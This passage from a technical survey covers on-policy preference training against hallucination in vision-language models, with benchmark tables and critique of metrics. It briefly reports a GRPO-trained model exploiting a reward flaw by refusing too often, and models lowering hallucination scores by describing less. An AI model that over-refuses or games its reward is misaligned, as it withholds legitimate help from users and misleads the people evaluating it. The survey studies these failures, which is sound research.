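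Some newer methods avoid the mismatch by having the model write its training answers without any extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, which *OPD-V* (2026) describes as a standard way to improve visual reasoning, a copy of the model receives the extra information and acts as a teacher. The student writes an answer without it and learns from the teacher's next-token predictions at each step, so no preference pairs are needed. The extra information can also be visual. In Vision-OPD, the teacher sees a crop of the relevant region while the student sees the full image. *VisAlloc* (2026) builds on this method and also selects which examples and tokens to train on. However, according to *OPD-V*, a model may make too little use of the extra information.

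### Cost, judges and mistakes

OPA-DPO needs much less work to build its data, while ViPSy has simpler training. These counts follow from the published settings, assuming one call to GPT-4V per answer and one ViPSy pair per image:

| | OPA-DPO | ViPSy |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,800 | 7,000 |
| Texts by the model in training, per image | 1 | 16 |
| Generated images, per image | 0 | 8 |
| Calls to a stronger model, per image | 1 | 10 |
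| Training | SFT, then DPO with a three-part loss | Ordinary DPO |

ViPSy makes about 70,000 calls to its judge, compared with 4,800 calls to GPT-4V for OPA-DPO. ViPSy's judge and main image generator have downloadable weights, so a laboratory can run them on its own hardware, but neither paper gives a total cost. Nine of ViPSy's ten calls per image are for making the cue. Without the cue, the method would need only one call per image and would still provide most of the improvement.

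In Nam and Jeong's comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy had a HalRate of 9.6% on AMBER and OPA-DPO had 13.7%. On the 13B model, the rates were 9.2% and 9.4%. Because the comparison is between complete methods, it does not show whether a cue is better than a correction.

Both methods depend on a capable outside model, but for different tasks. GPT-4V has to find each error and write a correction. ViPSy's judge has to recognise what two images have in common and choose between finished descriptions, which may be easier. ViPSy gave similar results with other judges, but these were also strong models, so it is unclear how well it would work with a weak one.

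A wrong correction probably does more damage than a wrong cue. If GPT-4V wrongly changed the mouse on the desk to a phone in its corrected answer, OPA-DPO would fine-tune the model on that answer, treat it as preferred in the language loss and protect it with the anchor. GPT-4V would presumably also label the sentence as a misreading of the image, which would triple its weight in the image loss. OPA-DPO has no later step where another judge could catch the mistake.

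If ViPSy's cue wrongly mentioned a phone, some of the eight descriptions might still leave it out, and the judge would check the photograph again before choosing. If all eight mentioned it, both answers in the pair would contain the same mistake, so DPO would do little to favour the phone. The greatest danger is that only some descriptions mention the phone and the judge still detects one in the photograph. This could easily happen, because the same model makes the cue and selects the pair. Nam and Jeong acknowledge that the pairs may inherit errors from the judge and the image generator.

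Neither paper reports how often the corrections or cues were wrong. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), which studies self-distillation for safety, points out that extra information about an image can itself be an interpretation, unlike the known correct solutions used in some reasoning tasks. Developers therefore need to check this information before they train a model on it.

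## How are a model's own answers collected, judged and refreshed?

To train a model on its own answers, developers usually choose images and prompts, sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, and judge the answers. They then drop the prompts that yield no useful pair of answers, train on the rest with DPO, and repeat these steps with the updated model.

### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

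A prompt is most useful when the model answers it well on some tries and badly on others. The samples may all be correct if the prompt is easy, or all contain the same mistake if it is very hard. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave candidate prompts to four open models and kept only those on which the models disagreed. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew prompts more widely, from datasets of everyday photographs, films, landmarks and images that contain text, and used 4,000 in each round.

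Taking more samples makes it less likely that every answer contains the same mistake. Yu, Hong and colleagues sample 32 answers per prompt.

RLAIF-V keeps the prompt and sampling settings fixed and changes only the random seed, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. To test this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. When both answers came from LLaVA, 10.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucination after training. The rate was 25.7% when they replaced the chosen answers with the dataset's human corrections. The annotators had corrected answers from other models, so the corrections differed from LLaVA's answers in both style and content. The result agrees with the swap experiment on ground-truth answers described earlier.

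However, training a model on its own answers achieves little without a judge. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 of its own unfiltered descriptions. Its HalRate on AMBER, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination, barely changed, from 31.2% to 30.6%. Fine-tuning on descriptions from Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model, raised the rate to 62.7%. The share of object mentions that were wrong rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%, so LLaVA may have learned to write longer descriptions like the stronger model's, with more chances for a mistake in each.

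### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long description can be right about five things and wrong about two, which makes it hard to score as a whole. RLAIF-V breaks the task into smaller ones:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. It turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
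3. A vision-language model looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
4. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely.

For the desk photograph, the description with a laptop, a green lamp and a mouse would score −1 if the judge rejected only the mouse. The description with a mouse and a cup of coffee would score −2 and become the rejected answer.

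Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared this procedure with asking for a single overall score and with GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback. They also measured how often people agreed that the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 54.5% before training.

| How the preferences were made | Pairs that people agreed with | Object HalBench, answer level, after training |
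|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim by claim, with a smaller judge | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| One overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

As a judge, an open model gave overall scores that were almost useless for training, but its answers to simple questions worked well. Training on its judgments also produced better results than training on VLFeedback, although the model is smaller than VLFeedback's judge and people agreed with it slightly less often. On-policy answers may have contributed, as in other cases, because VLFeedback's answers come from a pool of models.

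Counting wrong claims favours answers that make few claims. A description that mentions only the laptop scores 0, while one with ten correct claims and one error scores −1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore remove pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. Even then, a chosen answer can leave out important objects and make safe remarks instead.

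After four rounds with LLaVA-NeXT-34B as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 10.5% on Object HalBench, compared with 12.6% for the judge itself. A model can therefore hallucinate less in its descriptions than the model that judged it.

### Why the better answer may still be wrong

The answer that wins a comparison may still contain errors. Suppose one description of the desk mentions a nonexistent mouse, and another mentions a nonexistent phone and cup of coffee. The first is preferred because it has one error rather than two. DPO then raises the probability of the first description relative to the second, including the words about the mouse, because they appear only in the chosen answer. If the mouse is already the model's most common mistake, training on this pair reinforces it.

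To keep errors out of the chosen answers, Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier that labels a whole answer as hallucinated or clean. The classifier is based on Qwen2-VL-7B, and its input includes the image, the question, a correct answer and the answer to be judged. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, produced the training labels by comparing 8,400 LLaVA answers with reference answers from the POVID dataset.

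The labels therefore depend on the reference answers. If a reference answer leaves out the notebook, DeepSeek-V3 cannot check whether a notebook is there. It is told that the references may be incomplete, but it still has to guess. The method also needs a reference answer for every training prompt, which limits it to datasets that have them.

For each prompt, the classifier scores five samples. The clean sample with the lowest probability of hallucination becomes the chosen answer, and the hallucinated sample with the highest becomes the rejected answer. If all five are clean or all are hallucinated, the method drops the prompt. Keeping these prompts raised the post-training hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 65%.

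The filter removes nearly half of the training pairs. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being clean, only about 6% of prompts would have five answers that were all clean or all flawed. The answers to a prompt evidently tend to be right or wrong together, so a few more samples will often not include a clean one. The filter also removes the images that the model finds hardest, so the model learns nothing from them.

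### Giving some pairs more weight

Yu, Xu and colleagues also multiply each pair's loss by a weight that depends on its margin $M$:

$$w(M)=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{M})(1+\nu e^{-M})}+\frac{2}{\nu+1},\qquad \nu=3$$

The first term is the probability of a tie under the Rao-Kupper model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. The weight is 1 when the margin is zero, 0.92 at a margin of 1 or −1, and 0.61 at 3 or −3. It approaches 0.5 as the margin grows in either direction. Setting $\nu=1$ gives ordinary DPO.

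The reasoning is that a large positive margin means the model has already learned the pair, while a large negative one may mean the label is wrong. The weight matters mostly for pairs with negative margins. DPO already gives a pair with a margin of 3 only 5% of the maximum gradient weight, so reducing that further changes little. DPO would give a pair with a margin of −3 95% of the maximum, and the new weight lowers this to 58%.

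The filter had a much larger effect than reweighting, which reduced the hallucination rate from 13.7% to 12.3% on Object HalBench and from 34% to 30% on MMHal-Bench. These reductions amount to about four answers on each benchmark and could easily be due to chance.

This on-policy round followed the round with ground-truth answers described earlier, so the final result depends partly on off-policy data.

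### Checking each sentence with object detectors

SENTINEL replaces the language-model judge with two object detectors. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that hallucinations become more common towards the end of a description, and that removing one from the second sentence made later ones less likely. Their method therefore builds a description one sentence at a time:

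1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions.
3. Two detectors, GroundingDINO and YOLO-World, look for each object. If neither finds it, the object counts as hallucinated. If both find it, it counts as real. If they disagree, the method ignores it.
4. A sentence with only real objects becomes the chosen answer, and one with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected answer.
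5. The clean sentence joins the text so far, and the process repeats.

After "A laptop stands on a desk", the model might generate "A notebook lies beside the laptop" and "A mouse lies beside the laptop". DPO treats the earlier text as part of the prompt and compares only these two sentences. This gives a more precise signal than comparing two full descriptions, where one error may appear among many correct statements.

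Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 of these pairs lowered its answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%, and its HalRate on AMBER from 35.5% to 14.6%. Its accuracy on general questions about images hardly changed. Keeping the earlier text free of hallucinations was important. When Peng and colleagues continued from the model's most probable sentence instead, the rate on Object HalBench was 8.6%, and when they continued from a hallucinated sentence, it was 14.3%.

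They also had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in each pair, which made the wording off-policy. The hallucination rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while the score on MM-Vet fell from 32.6 to 31.3. Who worded the sentences apparently mattered little for hallucination, as long as the objects in them reflected the model's own successes and mistakes. The effect was much smaller than in the experiments that also changed the content of the answers.

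Detectors can confirm that a lamp exists but not that it is green, switched on or to the left of the laptop, so a sentence that calls the green lamp red would pass. Object HalBench and AMBER's description scores have the same limitation, so SENTINEL's judge checks for the same kind of error that these scores count. However, SENTINEL also improved LLaVA's answers to AMBER's yes/no questions on all six types of hallucination tested.

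### Can the model judge itself?

A model may recognise errors it has made in its own writing. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, then asked it about each object it had invented, with questions such as "Is there a clock in the image?" When the model answered "no", they deleted the object from the description. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 49% to 36%.

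This test exaggerates how well the model can check itself, because its questions covered only the objects that the dataset's labels showed to be invented. A model that always answered "no" would have got a perfect score. A fair test would also include questions about the real objects and count how many the model wrongly rejected.

Their method, OSCAR, uses this ability to build preference pairs. It explores possible descriptions with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. At each step the model proposes several next sentences, and the search spends more effort on the branches that have scored well so far. Each sentence receives the sum of two rewards:

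- The model looks at the image and the sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence mentions no absent object.
- The model completes the description. If the result mentions any object that is not in COCO's labels for the image, the reward is zero. Otherwise the model rates the description's logic, fluency and repetition from 0 to 10, and the method divides the rating by 10.

In the search, a poor ending lowers the value of the sentence that led to it. OSCAR then pairs the best full description with the worst, and also pairs good sentences with bad ones that follow the same text.

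OSCAR is only partly self-judged because its second reward relies on human labels. After one round, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 45.6% with only the self-check, 44.0% with only the label-based reward and 32.0% with both. The self-check therefore helped more when added to the label-based reward than when used alone.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues had more success with OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model that judged its own claims without labels. Its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench, and from 52.7% to 35.6% on a separate test in which people checked the answers. Breaking answers into short questions probably helped, and the larger model may also have been a better judge from the start.

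After DPO training, a model can also judge its own answers, because the implicit reward can rank new ones. When the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 32 answers and the method kept the one with the highest implicit reward per token, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the selection from favouring short answers. In a related test with 64 answers, the selected ones were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without this division and 3.9 words longer with it. Producing each final answer this way takes many times more computation.

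### Adding errors instead of finding them

APASI (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no judge, because the model makes the rejected answer by damaging its own description of an image. The original description is the chosen answer. The model replaces about a fifth of the sentences, usually just one, and more often from near the end.

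The replacement imitates the way hallucinations tend to arise. APASI records which objects the model often mentions together across all its descriptions. It then picks an object that is missing from this description but usually appears with the objects in it, and starts a sentence such as "There is a mouse". The model finishes the sentence without seeing the image.

The chosen description may already contain hallucinations. The object added to the rejected description may also really be in the photograph, because APASI checks only that the chosen description does not mention it. If the model had overlooked the notebook on the desk, APASI could add a sentence about a notebook and train the model to reject a true statement.

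The method still reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.0% to 38.1% in one round. Adding random objects instead of likely ones gave 44.4%, and swapping single words instead of whole sentences gave 49.6%. When the model continued without being given an object to mention, the rate rose to 66.7%, probably because many of the new sentences were not hallucinated, so the labels were meaningless.

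When Lu and colleagues used the dataset's reference answers as the chosen ones, the rate was again 38.1%, so the model's own answers had no advantage here, unlike in the experiments on sampled pairs. In both versions, the rejected answer was a copy of the chosen one with an error added, so the model learned mainly from that error. The main benefit of the model's own answers was that they are available for any image, and training on 130,000 images instead of 23,000 lowered the rate to 23.2%.

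### Checklists for harder questions

Counting false objects is of little use for judging an answer that explains a chart or solves a science problem. For such tasks, Yu, Hong and colleagues developed rDPO, which uses a rubric for each prompt, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Strong models write the rubrics once, and developers can reuse them to judge answers from any model.

Each item has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is either essential or additional. If a question asks how many people on a chart's staff list work part-time, an essential item might be the correct number, and an additional item might be the column that shows it. A judge scores each item three times, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 each time. The method then takes the median score for each item and adds up the weighted medians.

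To be chosen, an answer needs a high total score and full credit on every essential item, except that it may get partial credit on one. The rejected answer must fail an essential item or get only partial credit on at least two. This rule addresses cases where the better answer is still wrong. Dropping it lowered the average score on the researchers' own benchmark from 61.0 to 58.4.

The researchers tested rubrics on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The baseline selected pairs from the model's samples by outcome instead.

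| Training | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Pairs selected by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Pairs selected by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

On-policy data selected by outcome made the model worse on all three tests. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and DPO then reinforces the whole response. Rubrics brought a modest gain of 1.6 points, but this model was already much stronger than LLaVA-1.5.

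rDPO scored 61.0 on the researchers' broader benchmark. They emphasise the gain over a version of the model told to answer concisely, which scored 52.4. The original model scored 59.5 without that instruction, so 7.1 of the 8.6 points gained made up for the drop the instruction caused.

### How pairs go stale

Preference pairs become outdated as the model trains, because they reflect the errors of the model that produced them. Suppose the model wrongly reports a mouse in 60% of its desk descriptions and a phone in 10%. After a round of training, the mouse appears in 5% and the phone has become the most common error. The old pairs still mostly reject the mouse, so further training on them gains little, and lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can have the side effects described earlier. The chosen answers also become outdated, because the updated model may now write better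 ones.

RLAIF-V, OSCAR and APASI all deal with this by sampling again after each round. OSCAR's results show how the benefit changes:

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answer level, 7B | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Object HalBench, answer level, 13B | 44.8% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| AMBER Cover, 7B | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
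| AMBER Cover, 13B | 50.9% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% |

The first round brought most of the improvement for both models and most of the fall in Cover. Each round added 120,000 new pairs, so the later gains could have come from more data or longer training as well as from fresher answers. In APASI, three rounds on the same 23,000 images gave a rate of 31.7%, while a single round on the larger set gave 23.2%. More images lowered the rate more than fresh answers did, although the three-round version scored higher on MM-Vet (34.4 against 32.2).

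Yu, Hong and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They divided one dataset into three parts and trained on them in turn, updating the reference model each time. This scored 61.0, compared with 59.3 for training on all the data at once. They attribute the gain to the updated reference model, so part of the benefit of repeated rounds may not require new answers. Earlier, the OViP experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B found almost no difference between ordinary DPO and DPO with fresh answers.

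Pairs from another model can also remain useful. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, on the pairs from OmniLMM-12B's first round. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM had. Weaker models have more errors to remove, so the larger improvements do not show that these pairs worked better than pairs from the models' own answers would have.

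Collecting fresh data can take longer than training. On eight A100 graphics processors, RLAIF-V's four rounds for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 48 hours of data collection and 6 hours of training. APASI's three rounds took about 26 hours on eight older V100s, but only about 8 of those went to data construction because the method has no judge. When judging takes a lot of compute, using a single large batch saves little of it unless the batch also contains fewer answers, but a single batch is simpler to run and other models can reuse it.

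### Updating the answers and the judge together

Fully online training samples new answers throughout and can update the judge as well. PrefMind, from Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, trains two copies of Qwen3-VL, one to write answers and one to criticise them. It starts from 39,369 pairs with known preferences:

1. The critic compares the two answers, explains its view and picks one.
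2. The writer reads the explanation, gives its own and also picks one.
3. The critic reads the writer's explanation and decides again.
4. If the writer and the critic's final decision both match the known preference, the writer tries to improve on the preferred answer.
5. The critic compares the new answer with the old one, without being told which is which. The writer earns a reward if the critic prefers the new one.

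Both models also receive rewards for correct choices in the first three steps. PrefMind uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so it doesn't need a fixed pair of answers for the final step.

Zou and colleagues also trained models with other methods on the same data for comparison. PPO and GRPO are established reinforcement-learning methods that sample new answers during training and raise the probability of those with high rewards. Each score is an average over eight measures of safety, helpfulness and general ability.

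| Model size | No further training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | PrefMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| 4 billion | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| 8 billion | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind did best with the two larger models, but GRPO and DPO beat it with the smallest. The established online methods had no consistent advantage over DPO. PPO beat DPO at two model sizes, while GRPO did so at one and left the two larger models slightly worse than before training.

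The 4-billion-parameter model's results with GRPO show how online training can go wrong. On SIUO, a test of requests that become risky when text and image are combined, the share of safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7%, but the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to refuse too often. Fresh samples keep the data on-policy, but they also give the model more chances to exploit a flaw in the reward.

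Updating the judge did not fully solve unreliable judgements either. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the critic was less accurate after reading the writer's explanation than before, because the explanation sometimes led it to abandon a correct choice. Using separate models still produced an average gain of 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 when one model played both roles. None of the eight measures counts hallucinations directly, so these results cannot show whether PrefMind would reduce them more than repeated rounds of DPO.

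## Do fewer hallucinations mean better use of the image?

A model can lower its hallucination score by naming fewer objects, without using the image any better. Suppose a photograph contains ten labelled objects. The first answer names ten objects, two of which are not there, and the second names five, all of them real. The first has a CHAIR of 20% and a Cover of 80%, while the second has a CHAIR of 0% and a Cover of 50%. F1, which combines precision (the share of named objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that are named), is higher for the first answer (0.80 against 0.67). If both mistakes came in the second half of the first answer, the model could have produced the second answer by stopping halfway.

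### Signs of caution in published results

OPA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's object coverage (Cover) on AMBER from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models adopt a "slightly conservative strategy". The same tendency appears on the yes/no questions in POPE's adversarial version, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% while precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%.

Half of the 3,000 questions have "yes" as the correct answer, so we can work out how each type of error changed. Before training, the model answered "yes" about 1,340 times and was wrong in 146 of those cases. Afterwards, it answered "yes" about 1,070 times and was wrong in 47. It therefore made about 100 fewer false claims but wrongly answered "no" for about 170 more objects that were in the images.

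Most of this change happened during SFT, after which precision was already 95.4%. Cover did not fall during SFT, so a model can become more cautious about yes/no questions without leaving more out of its descriptions.

Methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it have a similar side effect. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tested six of them on three models and found that lower hallucination rates came with lower recall or less detail. One method, from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), cut the average caption from 61 words to 30 and recall from 78% to 70%. It still reduced hallucination when captions generated with and without it had the same 64-token limit, so shorter captions were not the only cause.

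### How much could the untrained model gain by stopping early?

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this effect in four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, CHAIR-DPO, was trained on a reward based on the CHAIR metric itself. Lee made the original LLaVA model more likely to end its caption at every step, until its recall matched a trained model's. With greedy decoding, this only cuts the original caption short.

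The table shows results on 500 COCO images. The hallucination rate is the share of object mentions that are wrong, and the last column gives the share of the improvement that early stopping reproduced.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recall | F1 | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption | Reproduced by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 90 | 3.2 | – |
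| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 93 | 2.2 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 78 | 2.1 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 75 | 2.2 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 84 | 2.8 | Unclear |

Stopping the untrained model's responses early, to match RLAIF-V's recall, lowered its hallucination rate from 14.4% to about 7.6%. RLAIF-V's rate was a further 4.3 points lower, which early stopping cannot explain. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to separate reliably into the part that early stopping explains and the part it does not. None of the four trained models had a significantly higher F1 than the untrained model.

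On AMBER, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement, because RLAIF-V's Cover had hardly fallen. It reproduced 64% of the improvement for CHAIR-DPO and about 100% for CSR. The share of the gain that comes from describing less therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the method.

Caption length is a poor measure of this problem. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's, but they name one fewer kind of object on average. When Lee matched the captions by length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the improvement for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

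Making these three models write more recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. Before preference training, LLaVA's captions named nearly half of the real objects that the trained models missed, so it could often recognise them.

However, the omissions were not random. On a second set of 500 images, only about 40% of the objects that the untrained model named and the trained model left out were actually in the image; the rest were hallucinations. This trade-off might suit someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements, but not someone who needs a complete description.

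Lee also tested whether the trained models' preference for real objects depended on the image. Lee measured how much training had changed the probability of each object word in the untrained model's captions, first with the right image and then with an unrelated one. Only RLAIF-V showed a large preference for real objects that depended on the right image. This is more direct evidence of better image use than a lower hallucination rate is, but it applies to only one of the four models.

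RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the untrained model, depending on the version of POPE. In a similar control, Lee shifted the untrained model's balance between "yes" and "no" until it said "yes" as often as each trained model. Its accuracy then came within 0.8 points of theirs, so most of the loss comes from the trained models saying "yes" less often.

### Effects on other visual tasks

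If preference training improves a model's use of the image, the model should also do better on tasks other than description. Nam and Jeong tested several trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on four benchmarks of such tasks. HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other images. CV-Bench tests counting, position, depth and distance. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

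| Training | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 41.8 | 20.1 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 47.6 | 33.6 | 24.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 48.1 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

RLAIF-V lost almost 20 points on CV-Bench and 12 on HallusionBench, despite its low hallucination rate in descriptions. Its scores on MMStar and MMVP did not fall, so a general loss of visual ability is unlikely. Part of the drop may come from answer format, since a model trained to write careful descriptions may not give the short answers that a test requires. LLaVA-RLHF scored 20.1% on MMStar, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which also suggests a problem with answer format.

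ViPSy improved all four scores. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.7 points on MMStar, 1.9 on MMVP and 0.4 on CV-Bench, so the gains on these three tests are clearly larger than the variation between runs. MMVP counts a pair of similar pictures as correct only if the model answers the questions about both correctly, so being more cautious would not help much.

Nam and Jeong also examined the image encoder, which ViPSy updates during training. They froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output, using two, four or eight labelled examples per category. This test involves no written answers, so a model cannot improve its score by saying less. With eight examples, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 categories, rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. In a separate test of whether the encoder could distinguish the parts of a picture, recall rose from 34.7% to 35.9%.

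These gains suggest a slightly better encoder, but they are too small to explain the large fall in hallucinations. One of the other tests involves judging whether a sentence shown as an image is positive or negative. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% with or without ViPSy, which is no better than guessing, so ViPSy's small gains on this test mean little.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. If a model hallucinates in 45% of its answers, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 10 percentage points either way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the OPA-DPO model hallucinated in 45% of its answers and the RLAIF-V model in 38%, a difference of about seven answers. Grading by a language model adds the errors of judgement and sensitivity to style described earlier.

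Object HalBench and AMBER's description task have more images, but they check only which objects a description mentions, so they miss wrong positions and numbers. Such errors were common among the human corrections in RLHF-V.

Repeating correct objects can also improve a hallucination score. A description that mentions a laptop four times and an imaginary mouse once has an object-level hallucination rate of 20% on Object HalBench, but 50% if it mentions each once. In Lee's COCO captions, 57% to 65% of object mentions were repeats. Counting each kind of object once per caption raised the untrained model's hallucination rate from 14.4% to 26.4% and RLAIF-V's from 3.4% to 7.4%. RLAIF-V's relative improvement was about the same either way, so repetition does not explain it.

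Scores also differ between papers. The next table gives the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as reported by Yang and colleagues, Nam and Jeong, and Yu and colleagues, who trained the classifier that labels whole answers as clean or hallucinated.

| Training | Object HalBench, Yang | Object HalBench, Yu | Object HalBench, Nam and Jeong | AMBER, Yang | AMBER, Yu | AMBER, Nam and Jeong |
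|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| POVID | 50.7 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 34.3 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 13.0 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 13.7 |

Yang and colleagues report that POVID barely helped on Object HalBench, but Nam and Jeong report that it removed almost two fifths of the hallucinated descriptions. OPA-DPO is three points better than RLAIF-V in the first set of results and level with it in the last.

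Small numerical differences between computers are unlikely to cause gaps this large. When Lee ran RLAIF-V with two implementations of LLaVA, 123 of 500 captions changed, but the object-level hallucination rate rose only from 3.39% to 3.42%. Differences in prompts, length limits, scoring code or the version of the trained model are more plausible causes. Whatever the reason, a lead of a few points in one paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

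A correct answer does not prove that the model used the right part of the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes an example in which the model answered correctly but pointed to the wrong place. A benchmark that scores only the answer would mark this example as correct.

### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

Nam and Jeong also trained four newer models with ViPSy, each on pairs made from its own answers. The second column shows the average of the five hallucination rates described earlier, where lower is better. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

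| Model | Average hallucination score | AMBER HalRate | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.24 → 3.72 | 36.8 → 9.6 | 33.4 → 35.4 | 61.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 → 8.16 | 26.4 → 23.3 | 59.8 → 61.7 | 78.3 → 78.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 → 6.78 | 24.6 → 17.3 | 66.3 → 67.9 | 81.6 → 81.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 → 8.70 | 38.8 → 29.4 | 49.5 → 52.2 | 75.8 → 76.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 → 5.84 | 8.3 → 7.8 | 48.3 → 48.2 | 55.0 → 56.8 |

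Every model hallucinated less, but the average fell by only 12% to 25% in the newer ones, compared with 85% in LLaVA-1.5. On Object HalBench, Qwen2.5-VL's improvement from 9.0% to 7.6% is a difference of about four descriptions out of 300. CV-Bench scores fell slightly for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, so the gain in counting and spatial tasks did not appear in either model.

Newer models usually have fewer hallucinations to remove, which explains at most part of their smaller gains. Kimi-VL started with a higher HalRate than LLaVA-1.5 and still improved much less. ViPSy may suit LLaVA's particular mistakes, or the judge may be better at ranking the answers of a much weaker model.

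DPO may balance precision and recall better in a newer model. In work by Long and colleagues that Lee cites, DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on a measure that combines the two, which it did not do for the four LLaVA versions. But the combined score can rise even if recall falls, and Long and colleagues also studied how the same model's captions contained less information after on-policy reinforcement learning.

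The strongest models of 2026 are closed, so outside researchers can test how well these models see but cannot repeat the training experiments on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try.

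Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge attributed nearly the same share to perception. The shares also depend on the choice of questions. Only 58% of the questions included an image, and the researchers had kept only those that at least one earlier model got wrong.

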